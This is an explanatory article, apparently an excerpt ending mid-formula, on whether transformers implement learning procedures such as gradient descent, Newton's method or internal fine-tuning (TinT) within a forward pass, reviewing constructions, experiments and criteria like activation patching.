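# Can large language models run learning procedures inside themselves?

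## What does it mean for a language model to run a procedure inside itself?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the numbers that govern this computation, often billions of them, and they do not change in ordinary use. Even so, a language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they disagree about how it works. One proposal is that the model trains a second, smaller model inside itself while it processes the prompt. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) showed how to build a network that does this, and concluded that large pre-trained language models are "capable of performing intricate subroutines". Whether that conclusion follows depends on what counts as running a subroutine and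 what "capable" means.

### From prompt to prediction

Given the prompt `1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →`, a competent model will continue with 12. Before the network runs, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. This prompt has roughly ten. For each token, the network then looks up a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design for large language models, there may be from 12 to 96 layers or more, according to the textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Speech and Language Processing*. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. At position i it computes a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

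aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, for all j ≤ i

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from the token at position j, and αᵢⱼ is the share of vⱼ that position i takes. The share is large when a "query" vector computed at position i matches a "key" vector computed at position j. At the last arrow of the example, attention can draw on the 3 and the 6 that came after the earlier arrows. The other main part, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, typically sets negative results to zero or close to it, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector at that position, so later layers can use what earlier layers put there. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final arrow to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. To produce more text, the system appends the chosen token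 and runs the network again.

The weights are the entries of the matrices, and they are the same for every prompt. The activations are the vectors that the network computes as it processes a prompt. They also include the shares αᵢⱼ, which are called "attention weights" even though the network computes them anew each time. If the prompt changes to `1 → 5, 2 → 10, 4 →`, the activations change and the answer becomes 20, while the weights stay the same. So anything the model works out about a particular prompt must be in the activations.

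### Learning with fixed weights

Neural networks ordinarily learn by changing their weights, and the usual method is gradient descent. The smallest possible case will do to show it. Let the model be y = w·x, with a single weight w, and let the two examples in the prompt be its training data. Start from w = 0, measure the error as half the average squared difference between prediction and answer, and repeatedly move w a little in the direction that most reduces this error:

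w ← w − η · (1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

N is the number of examples and η is the step size. With η = 0.2, w goes from 0 to 1.5, then to 2.25, then to 2.625, halving the remaining distance to 3 at every step. The predictions for x = 4 are 0, 6, 9 and 10.5, approaching 12. Pretraining uses refined versions of this rule to adjust all of a language model's weights at once, training it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more specific dataset. One could fine-tune a language model on `1 → 3` and `2 → 6` and then give it only `4 →`. The change made by fine-tuning would last because it would be in the weights.

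Jurafsky and Martin define in-context learning as learning that improves a model's performance, or reduces some measure of error, without gradient-based updates to its parameters. When the conversation ends, the model loses whatever it picked up. Brown and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that their definition covered instructions as well as examples and did not require the network to be a transformer.

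A network with fixed weights is a fixed function from text to probabilities. Nobody trained it on this table, and processing the table doesn't permanently change it. So whatever makes its answer change when it is given two examples must already be part of the function.

The procedure need not be a learning algorithm, though. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts the theoretical explanations into two camps. The "algorithmic camp" holds that pretraining teaches the model to execute algorithms, which it then runs on the examples. The "representation camp" holds that the model already learned the task during pretraining and the examples only help to locate it. If the task is to multiply by three, the model did this many times during pretraining, and the prompt indicates that it should do so again. Some evidence favours this second view. The survey cites experiments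 on 12 models, including GPT-3, in which replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance only slightly. A procedure that fitted a rule to those labels should have done much worse. But the survey also cites tests in which larger models followed deliberately flipped labels, against what pretraining had taught them, and recognition of a familiar task explains that less well. Both explanations may be right, for different models or different tasks.

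### A definition that can fail

Panigrahi and colleagues call the outer network the simulator and the smaller model that it trains the auxiliary model. The simulator cannot change its weights during a forward pass, so the auxiliary model's weights must be stored in the simulator's activations if they are to change. In the running example, the language model would be the simulator and y = w·x the auxiliary model. The activations would contain a number representing w, which would be 0 in an early layer, 1.5 some layers later, and 2.25 later still. Training the auxiliary model in this way is internal fine-tuning. It is a special case of an internal subroutine, which is a multi-step procedure that a network carries out in its activations and whose intermediate results affect the output.

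A correct answer is no proof of such a thing. A network can output 12 without ever having represented 1.5. What one needs is a criterion for when a system implements one algorithm rather than another with the same results, and philosophers of computation have argued about that since the 1960s. An early answer required only a mapping from the states of the system to the states of the algorithm, such that the one sequence mirrors the other. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this is too lax. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that the mapping also respect cause and effect. Suppose someone interferes with the network, lets it run, and translates the result into the terms of the algorithm. The outcome must be the same as if they had made the corresponding change in the algorithm and run that. Formally,

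τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H the algorithm, i the interference, and τ and ω the translations of states and of interferences.

Activation patching puts this into practice by replacing some of a network's activations with those it computed for another input. For example, a small network might be thought to take exactly two gradient steps. On `1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →`, its value of w is 1.5 after the first step and 2.25 after the second, so it answers 9. On `1 → 5, 2 → 10, 4 →`, w is 2.5 after the first step. The experimenter puts that 2.5 in place of the 1.5 in the first prompt's forward pass and changes nothing else. If the network really performs the second step on the examples in the first prompt, w moves from 2.5 to 2.75 and the answer becomes 11. Any other answer would contradict the hypothesis. If the network instead recognises a multiplier and applies it, patching in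 the multiplier 5 would change its answer from 12 to 20.

How much of a procedure's detail a model has to match is partly a choice. Geiger and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent has many implementations, which differ in their update schedules and step sizes. The claim that a model does gradient descent therefore can't be tested until someone specifies the steps and the intermediate results.

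If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, it can also perform the computation attributed to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed that, with no limit on the translation, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. Allowing only simple, linear translations helps but doesn't guarantee a correct result. Sutter, Yao and colleagues give a counterexample in *Parasite Features* (2026). In their example, a model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects is given one extra neuron. The neuron registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a linear translation can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, and patching along the combination makes it look as if the subject's gender decided between "is" and "are". Sutter and colleagues also found spurious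 features of this sort in pre-trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement it.

A claim to have found an internal subroutine should meet four conditions. First, the researcher should state the procedure and its intermediate results in advance. Second, a simple readout should recover those results from identified activations, including on prompts not used to fit the readout. Third, patching the activations should change the later results and the output as the procedure predicts. Fourth, there should be some reason to think that the unmodified network uses the same pathway and that the experimenter's translation did not create it. Few studies meet all four conditions, so it helps to check which ones a given study meets.

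### Four claims

With the definition in hand, the statement that language models can run learning procedures inside themselves still has at least four readings.

The weakest claim, the existence claim, is that some setting of the weights makes a transformer carry out the procedure. This claim concerns only the architecture, so a mathematical construction is enough to establish it, without measuring an existing model. Panigrahi and colleagues gave such a construction for the fine-tuning of one transformer by another. They chose the weights by hand and showed that the resulting forward pass computes the required steps.

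The learnability claim is that training can find such weights. Deep learning theory routinely separates this from the claim that such weights exist. In Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), approximation theory covers which functions a network can represent efficiently, and optimisation theory covers when and why training reaches useful solutions. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) likewise notes that transformers can represent broad classes of functions, but that this does not imply they can learn them from a reasonable amount of data or computation. Supporting the learnability claim requires training a network and examining the result. According to the summary in *When Context Sticks* (2026), von Oswald and colleagues found that standard training can rediscover weights they had first constructed by hand. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites Akyürek and colleagues for the finding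 that transformers trained on linear regression emulate gradient descent and ridge regression (line-fitting with a penalty on large weights). But these networks were trained on sequences of regression problems and then tested on regression problems, so the results show what training can find when the training data require little else.

The presence claim is that ordinary pre-trained language models such as GPT or LLaMA contain the procedure, although nobody arranged their training text to produce it. The evidence has to come from those models, so investigators must locate the intermediate results in their activations and patch them while the model is learning from a prompt. A construction can suggest what to look for, and a small trained network can make the search seem worthwhile, but neither can replace that evidence. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge this near the end of their paper,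 where they call their insights into existing pre-trained models "limited". Their remark about intricate subroutines reads most naturally as a presence claim, or at least as a hint of one, but they support it with a construction.

The last claim is the as-if claim, that a model with a prompt behaves as though its weights had been updated. *Learning without training* (2025) develops this reading. An algebraic identity can support the claim, as can a close match between the outputs of the prompted model and those of a model with altered weights. Neither requires the network to compute the update. In the running example, the prompt acts as if it had set w to 3. The as-if claim would be true whether the network got close to 3 through several steps of gradient descent, calculated it directly with the formula Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 15/5, or simply recognized the three times table.

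If a pre-trained model contains the procedure, then suitable weights exist and some training has found them, so the presence claim implies the existence and learnability claims. Neither of those claims implies the presence claim, but a proof that no suitable weights can exist would refute all three. The as-if claim is separate because it describes the effect of a prompt, not the steps that produce it.

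*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) drew an early version of this distinction by separating two hypotheses. The first is that, for any transformer weights produced by self-supervised pretraining and any well-defined task, in-context learning is algorithmically equivalent to gradient descent on all or part of the model. The second is only that, for a given task, there exist transformer weights for which this equivalence holds. The paper argues that studies supporting the second hypothesis offer little evidence for the first, because they use hand-made weights or train models explicitly on sequences of examples from the same narrow family of tasks that they later test. Real language models instead acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting natural text.

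Their division is coarser than the fourfold one in some respects. The existential hypothesis covers both constructed and trained weights, so it doesn't separate existence from learnability. They also define algorithmic equivalence by outputs, requiring the model with the examples in its prompt to give the same predictions as the updated model without them. A match would establish only the as-if claim, although a mismatch counts against the equivalence. The universal hypothesis is far stronger than the presence claim, because a single pre-trained model that departs from gradient descent on a single task refutes it, even if some pre-trained models run gradient descent on some tasks.

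## How can a forward pass carry out gradient descent?

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves in a few lines of algebra that a single attention layer can simulate one step of gradient descent on an auxiliary linear model, y = w·x. Most later work starts from this proof.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the auxiliary model starts with weight w₀ and takes one step on the examples (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N). Its prediction for a new input x is then

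(w₀ + Δw)·x = w₀x − (η/N) Σⱼ (w₀xⱼ − yⱼ)·xⱼ·x

The right-hand side doesn't contain Δw. It is the old prediction minus a sum with one term per example. Each term is the error on that example times the product of the example's input and the new input. Attention computes sums of the same form, with the value vector in place of the error and the match between key and query in place of the product of inputs.

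Standard attention first passes the matches through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues leave this out, so a position's share is simply the product of query and key and can be negative or larger than 1. In this "linear attention", the vector eᵢ at position i changes as follows:

eᵢ ← eᵢ + P Σⱼ (W_V eⱼ) · (W_K eⱼ)ᵀ(W_Q eᵢ)

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce queries, keys and values, and the projection matrix P acts on the sum before the layer adds it to eᵢ. Each example takes up one position, with eⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ). The weights are:

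| Matrix | First row | Second row | Effect on (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_K | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | gives (x, 0) |
| W_V | 0, 0 | w₀, −1 | gives (0, w₀x − y) |
| P | η/N, 0 | 0, η/N | multiplies both entries by η/N |

With these weights, the sum at position i is −Δw·xᵢ. The layer adds this to the second entry, so (xᵢ, yᵢ) becomes (xᵢ, yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ). The new input x has its own position, which starts as (x, −w₀x). After the layer, its second entry is −(w₀ + Δw)·x, and multiplying by −1 gives the updated prediction. If inputs and outputs are vectors, identity matrices replace the 1s in the table and w₀ becomes a matrix.

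Suppose the starting weight w is 0, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and the step size is 0.2. The loss is again half the average squared error, so P multiplies by 0.2/2 = 0.1. The values are −2 and −4, and the keys are 1 and 2. At the query's position, the sum is (−2)(1)(3) + (−4)(2)(3) = −30, which P scales to −3. The second entry goes from 0 to −3, so the layer predicts 3. Gradient descent also predicts 3, after moving w from 0 to 1.

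The same layer also lowers the examples' targets from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 2. The new targets are the errors that a model with w = 1 still makes. A second layer with the same weights uses these errors as its targets. Its sum at the query is (−1)(1)(3) + (−2)(2)(3) = −15, so the entry falls by another 1.5 to −4.5 and the prediction rises to 4.5. Each further layer halves the distance to the true answer, 6, giving predictions of 5.25 and then 5.625.

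As von Oswald and colleagues put it, the step updates the data and leaves the weights unchanged, so no activation holds the weights 1 and 1.5. An experimenter could still read out and patch the procedure's intermediate results, which are remaining errors and provisional predictions. Someone who searched this network for a stored copy of w could wrongly conclude that it was not learning.

The construction depends on the prompt's length and on how attention is masked. P contains the number of examples, so the step size is wrong for a prompt of a different length. The query must also be left out of the attention sum. In the first layer its value is 0, so including it would have no effect, but in the second its entry is −3, and including it would make the prediction 1.8. The linear transformer in *Context Collapse* uses a mask to leave it out. Language models use a different mask, which stops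 each position from attending to later ones, so the first example's target would be corrected using that example alone. With that mask, stacked layers no longer compute ordinary gradient descent. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, describe the result as a biased algorithm and expect it to be slower.

The construction puts xⱼ and yⱼ in one vector, whereas in a prompt they come one after the other. An extra attention layer can copy each output next to its input. The 2022 paper also shows that a feed-forward layer placed before the attention layer can turn x into features m(x). The network then fits a linear model to these features, which lets it learn curves. Gradient descent still updates only the last layer of the auxiliary model.

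At about the same time, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers with softmax and feed-forward layers in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). Their construction uses four operations (copy, multiply, divide, and add with fixed coefficients), each of which fits in one layer. For inputs with d entries, the transformer can take a gradient step on one example using a constant number of layers and vectors of length proportional to d. If the vectors grow as d², it can instead update an exact ridge regression solution to include one more example.

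Exact solutions are harder for linear attention because it cannot divide. The best weight in the example is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 10/5. Gradient descent approaches this value by multiplying and adding. Its weights 1, 1.5 and 1.75 are the partial sums of 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches 2. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives the inability to divide as the reason earlier studies kept finding gradient descent. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), constructs a transformer with masked linear attention that implements the exact least-squares formula for a simple regression task. So gradient descent is one of several options even in this stripped-down architecture, and experiments are needed to determine which one training produces.

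### What training finds

The first experiments tested whether transformers could learn a function from examples in a prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on random regression problems rather than text. Each prompt had its own weight vector with 20 entries, and a 12-layer model with 9.5 million parameters had to predict each output from its input and the preceding input-output pairs. On new functions, its squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with 1 for always answering 0. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because even the best match for a given prompt among the 32 million weight vectors seen in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

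Garg and colleagues got similar results with harder functions. For small neural networks, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.17, the same as for a network trained on those examples. For decision trees its error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard tree-fitting program. But the linear-regression model worked properly only on inputs near the scale of its training data. Tripling the inputs raised its error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58, while exact least squares would still have made no error.

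Von Oswald and colleagues began with the smallest possible model, a single layer of linear attention. They trained it on prompts of ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs and compared it with their construction on 10,000 new problems. The predictions matched almost perfectly, as did the weights after correction for an arbitrary scaling factor. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either. When the inputs grew beyond the training range, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. In so small a network, matching weights are enough to establish the mechanism, and activation patching would add nothing. However, the network could have learned very few other algorithms, because without softmax it can compute only sums of products.

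Deeper models left plain gradient descent behind. Linear-attention models with two or five layers beat two or five gradient steps. They matched a variant that the authors call GD++, in which every layer also transforms the inputs:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)·x

Here X holds all the inputs in the prompt and γ is a small number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so a single step size works better across all directions. For the five-layer model, the match required a separate step size and γ for each layer, and averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved the loss. The agreement was weaker with softmax restored. When inputs and outputs came at separate positions, a two-layer model matched one gradient step, apparently because it used its first layer for copying.

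In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) showed more generally that transformers can learn gradient descent with preconditioning that adapts to the data. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix that evens out progress across directions. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent account to softmax attention and classification.

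Akyürek and colleagues varied the size of full transformers and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods on eight-dimensional problems with up to 40 examples. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was still poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched exact least squares. With noise added to the outputs, a large model behaved like ridge regression with the statistically optimal penalty for that amount of noise. These results suggest that transformers approximate gradient descent when they have too few layers to carry out a better method.

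They also probed the network's internal activations on four-dimensional problems. They could recover the vector Σxᵢyᵢ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12, which is the order in which one would calculate them. So this network, unlike the construction, seems to represent the weights of its auxiliary model. The evidence is preliminary, as they say, because it rests on probes alone, and the best probe was itself a small neural network.

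The sharpest challenge to the gradient-descent account came from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They argued that deep transformers behave much more like Newton's method, which approximates the missing division directly. Let S be the matrix XᵀX, where the rows of X are the example inputs. (With one-dimensional inputs it is simply Σxᵢ².) The method improves an estimate M of its inverse by repeating

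M ← 2M − MSM

and then multiplies M by Σxᵢyᵢ to get the weights. In the example S is 5 and Σxᵢyᵢ is 10. Starting from M = 0.1, the successive predictions for the query 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98, while gradient descent gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. The first two are identical, so a shallow model could not tell the methods apart on this prompt. After that Newton's method squares the remaining fraction of the error at every step, and gradient descent only halves it.

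Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on 20-dimensional problems, froze it, and fitted a new output readout to each layer. They then found how many steps of gradient descent, and how many of Newton's method, best reproduced the errors in each layer's predictions. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. They also tried inputs that varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, with different directions in every prompt. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps on such data, which is more than a 12-layer network can carry out separately. The transformer did about as well as 21 Newton iterations. Unlike the transformer, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time) favoured recent examples after the same training, as gradient descent does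 when it takes the examples one by one.

Fu and colleagues backed this up with a construction that performs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, although it lets every position attend to every other, which their trained models could not do. They do not claim that the trained models use Newton's method in particular, since another fast method, BFGS, fits about as well. The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. GD++ already corrects for uneven directions, and Fu and colleagues note a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and reach similar speeds. In both accounts, deep transformers use information about curvature that plain gradient descent ignores. The comparison does rule out, at least for regression, the simple picture of one plain gradient step per layer.

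### How many tasks it takes

All these models were trained on prompts that nearly always contained a new function. A model trained on only a few functions could instead memorise them and use the prompt to identify which one applies, as the "representation camp" supposes that language models do. If it had been trained only on doubling and multiplying by five, it would treat `1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →` as a noisy case of doubling and answer about 8.

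Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the number of training tasks at which a transformer switches from recognising those tasks to learning new ones from the prompt. They trained eight-layer transformers on eight-dimensional noisy regression, drawing the weight vectors from a fixed list of M tasks. They compared each model with two ideal predictors. The first averages the M weight vectors on the list according to how well each explains the prompt. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal for new tasks. Up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression.

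The more telling test was to train for longer on the same number of tasks. This made the model more like ridge regression if the number of tasks was above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like the predictor that uses the list of training tasks if it was below. The result above the threshold is odd because the predictor that uses the list has the lowest possible training loss, so the models were getting better at unseen tasks at the expense of their training objective. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Doubling the number of dimensions only about doubled the threshold, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension.

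Garg and colleagues had measured how well a model did after a fixed amount of training, and reported that 10,000 distinct weight vectors were enough for nearly full accuracy in 20 dimensions. That figure looks lower than the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but their threshold measures something different, the point at which further training stops pulling the model back towards its list.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) confirmed the shift from memorising to generalising in several settings, including linear regression and a task of drawing balls from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Above the lower one, the circuit that generalises forms before the network memorises the tasks, because memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, while the generalising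 circuit takes about the same time regardless. The higher threshold probably reflects a limit on how many tasks the network can store and retrieve. This would fit Raventós and colleagues' finding that the threshold was lower in their smaller model.

The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) drew training tasks from a cap on the sphere of possible weight vectors, varied the size of the cap, and tested models on tasks from the opposite end of the sphere. Models trained on a narrow cap learned a specialised solution that failed on the test tasks. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees, models generalised to the whole sphere, whatever the number of dimensions. A model trained on many tasks can therefore still fail to learn a general procedure if the tasks are too similar.

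### Learning to learn from sequences

A prompt made up of labelled pairs strongly suggests that the task is regression. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues removed that hint by training transformers to predict the next vector in sequences that weren't divided into inputs and targets. Each vector was a fixed linear transformation of the one before, s_{t+1} = W·s_t, with a different W for every sequence. To predict well, the model has to estimate W from the sequence so far.

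After training, a single layer of linear attention that received each vector together with its predecessor again performed one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In a six-layer version, 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with almost no loss of performance. The resulting formula was hard to interpret, but linear probes showed that two quantities became easier to read out from layer to layer. One was the next vector, and the other was the current vector multiplied by an approximate inverse of the data matrix, which is needed to solve least squares in a single step. The paper describes the algorithm as a hybrid that reduces the error and improves the conditioning of the problem at the same time.

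Much of this carried over to a standard seven-layer transformer with softmax and feed-forward layers. Its first attention layer learned to attach each vector to the one before it, which creates the input–output pairs that the construction requires. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any one of the later softmax layers with a linear one changed the loss very little. The model's error also fell with sequence length almost exactly as the error of seven steps of the theoretical algorithm did, even though that algorithm was tuned to predict well, not to imitate the transformer. These results are good evidence that the later layers do something close to least squares, but they don't show that each layer computes the step that the theory assigns to it.

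When given ordinary regression problems, which they had never been trained on, these models made smaller errors as the number of examples grew. They had therefore acquired the ability to learn from examples as a by-product of predicting sequences. They did worse than the best method because the first layer pairs every vector with the next, so it also pairs each answer with the unrelated question that follows. With n examples, this creates n − 1 false pairs, and the error rises at first before falling.

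Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that training one layer of linear attention on sequences of this kind converges to a single step of gradient descent under two conditions. The layer must start from a special arrangement of weights that are mostly zero, and certain averages of products of the first vector's entries must be zero. The second condition keeps the layer's off-diagonal weights at zero during training, and it holds when the entries are independent with mean zero and finite moments. The researchers also proved that for other data, the trained layer will in general not perform plain gradient descent unless one imposes extra structure on its weights. In simulations, more common starting weights gave similar results.

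Even when training does find gradient descent, one step may not be enough to solve the task. If the first vector comes from a standard normal distribution, which satisfies the condition, the trained layer still fails to predict the sequence correctly. In the one-dimensional case, each number in the sequence is the previous one times λ, where |λ| = 1. One step from zero estimates λ as c·|s₁|²·λ, where s₁ is the first number and c is fixed by training. This estimate is correct only when |s₁|² = 1/c, so no fixed c works for starting values of different sizes.

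### What carries over to language models

These small models have much in common with language models. Garg and colleagues and Fu and colleagues used a smaller version of the GPT-2 architecture, and the sequence models learned by predicting what comes next. They also share a component with language models. The layer that attaches each vector to its predecessor is the first half of an "induction head", a circuit that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. The appearance of induction heads during the training of language models coincides with a jump in in-context learning. But the second half of an induction head finds the most similar earlier item and copies what came after it. This relies on the sharp selectivity of softmax, while gradient descent needs attention to be nearly linear. Finding the first half in a language model therefore doesn't show whether copying or gradient descent follows.

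In the regression prompts, the number 3 enters the network as the quantity 3, so multiplying a key by a query multiplies actual numbers. A language model instead looks up a learned vector for the token "3", and earlier layers would have to turn such vectors into quantities that multiply correctly before the construction could work. For words and sentences, it isn't even clear what those quantities would be.

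The largest difference between these models and real language models is still the training data, which required the small models to learn little besides regression or a simple rule for predicting the next vector. Shen and colleagues also object that the weights in these studies do not resemble those of real language models. The researchers were mostly careful about extending their results to such models. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their 2022 findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process", and Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models learn in this way. Raventós and colleagues thought that a moderate threshold for the number of training tasks might mean that language models could learn many tasks from a prompt, even tasks unlike anything in their training text. They added that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks and count them. Without such a count,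 nobody can tell whether a language model is above or below the threshold.

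## Can a transformer fine-tune a second transformer while it reads?

The constructions by von Oswald and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues train a linear auxiliary model, which is far too simple to continue a sentence. Panigrahi and colleagues built a simulator, TinT (short for Transformer in Transformer), whose auxiliary model is itself a transformer. In one forward pass, TinT fine-tunes a small pre-trained language model on the first part of a text and then uses it to predict the rest. They used GPT-2 and OPT-125M as auxiliary models, each with about 125 million weights.

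### One gradient step in four stages

Call the auxiliary model's weights θ, the first part of the text ξ and the rest ξ′. TinT works as follows:

1. It runs the auxiliary model on ξ and computes the loss L, which is large if the model gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next.
2. It goes back through the auxiliary model from the last layer to the first to find the gradient of the loss, ∇L.
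3. It updates the weights to θ′ = θ − η∇L.
4. It runs the auxiliary model on ξ′ with the weights θ′ and outputs the predictions.

The second stage is backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a deep network. It starts from the error at the output and computes, layer by layer, how changing each layer's output would change the loss. To take several gradient steps, TinT repeats the first three stages, and each repetition makes the simulator deeper. The text ξ can be a set of labelled examples, with ξ′ as a new question, or the opening of an article.

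If it only had to run the first stage, a large network could contain GPT-2 as a component, with θ among its own fixed weights. But the fourth stage needs θ′, and the difference between θ′ and θ depends on the text, so it must be in the activations. Von Oswald and colleagues' network worked without forming the new weight, and a deeper network could in principle do the same layer by layer. TinT instead stores the weights themselves in the activations, where later layers can read and overwrite them.

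### Weights in the place of words

TinT puts the auxiliary weights at extra positions in front of the text, an idea Panigrahi and colleagues took from a construction by Giannou and colleagues. The vectors at these positions, called prefix embeddings, have the same format as token vectors but contain rows of a weight matrix.

In the multiplication example from earlier, let the auxiliary model be y = w·x, with w = 0 at a prefix position and the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) after it. Each example attends to the prefix, and the match between x and w gives the prediction w·x = 0, so the errors are −3 and −6. For the update, the prefix position attends to the examples, with each error as the share and −η·x as the value. With η = 0.1, the sum is (−3)(−0.1) + (−6)(−0.2) = 1.5, which the layer adds to w. (TinT sums the errors, while the earlier rule averaged them, so a step size of 0.1 here has the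 same effect as 0.2 there.) A new input of 4 then attends to the prefix and gets 6. An experimenter could find the weight 1.5 in these activations, and replacing it with 2.5 would change the answer to 10.

In a real transformer, w becomes a matrix W, and GPT-2's matrices have 768 rows or more. TinT needs three operations for each linear layer y = Wx. Below, wᵢ is row i of W, and ∂y is the gradient of the loss with respect to y.

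| Operation | Formula | Which position attends to which | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | yᵢ = wᵢ·x | token to prefix | wᵢ·x | a marker for row i |
| Backward | ∂x = Σᵢ (∂y)ᵢ wᵢ | token to prefix | (∂y)ᵢ | wᵢ |
| Update | wᵢ ← wᵢ − η Σₜ (∂yₜ)ᵢ xₜ | prefix to tokens | (∂yₜ)ᵢ | −η xₜ |

Since all three operations use the same stored rows, TinT never needs a transposed copy of the matrix. Like the earlier constructions, these layers use linear attention. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that softmax attention can approximate it closely if the layer has twice as many heads and the sequence has one extra token. (Heads are the parallel parts of an attention layer, each of which works on its own slice of the vectors.)

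### From trillions of parameters to under two billion

Some earlier designs treated the simulating transformer as a Turing machine, with each token's vector as a workspace. The simulator copies a weight vector into the workspace and then multiplies it by the input there. For vectors of 768 numbers, copying takes 1.7 million parameters. Multiplying takes 4.7 million, because a feed-forward layer can only approximate a product of two activations by combining nonlinear functions. A single dot product therefore needs 6.4 million parameters. Panigrahi and colleagues estimate that a simulator built this way would need trillions of parameters, and a rough count gives a similar figure. A 768 × 768 matrix requires 768 dot products, or 4.9 billion parameters if each has its own module. GPT-2 has the equivalent of 12 such matrices in each of its 12 layers, so the forward pass needs about 700 billion.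 The backward pass and the update would each need about as many, bringing the total to about 2 trillion.

Prefix embeddings avoid most of the parameters otherwise needed to multiply activations, because attention already does this multiplication when it matches queries with keys. One attention module with 1.7 million parameters can compute the dot product. Making that module compute many dot products at once further reduces the number of parameters needed.

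With one row per prefix position, a 768 × 768 matrix would add 768 positions to the sequence. TinT stacks four rows at each position, which reduces the number to 192 but makes the vectors four times as wide, at 3,072 numbers. It also cuts every row, and the input vector, into three shards of 256 numbers, so it can use 12 attention heads instead of four with one row each. Each head multiplies one shard of one row by the matching shard of the input. Adding the three partial products for a row gives one entry of Wx.

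The partial products come out scattered across the output vector. A general linear layer could rearrange them, but it would need 3,072², or 9.4 million, parameters. Since the pieces that belong together lie in a regular pattern, TinT can rearrange them with operations on small blocks, which need about 0.8 million parameters. According to the paper's formulas, a complete module that multiplies by a 768 × 768 matrix has about 5 million parameters, a thousandth of the 4.9 billion above.

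The feed-forward matrices of the auxiliary model are four times as large as its attention matrices. TinT splits each one into four parts and uses the same module for every part, changing only the contents of the prefix. The prefix's 192 vectors of 3,072 numbers hold exactly one 768 × 768 matrix, so TinT has to load different weights into it at each stage of the computation anyway.

The size theorem gives the total. Let the auxiliary model have L layers, vectors of width D, H attention heads and a maximum text length T, let S be the number of rows stacked at each prefix position, and let m be the smaller of S² and H. The number of parameters is then

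L · [c₁S²D²/m + c₂SDm + c₃(SDT + D²)/m]

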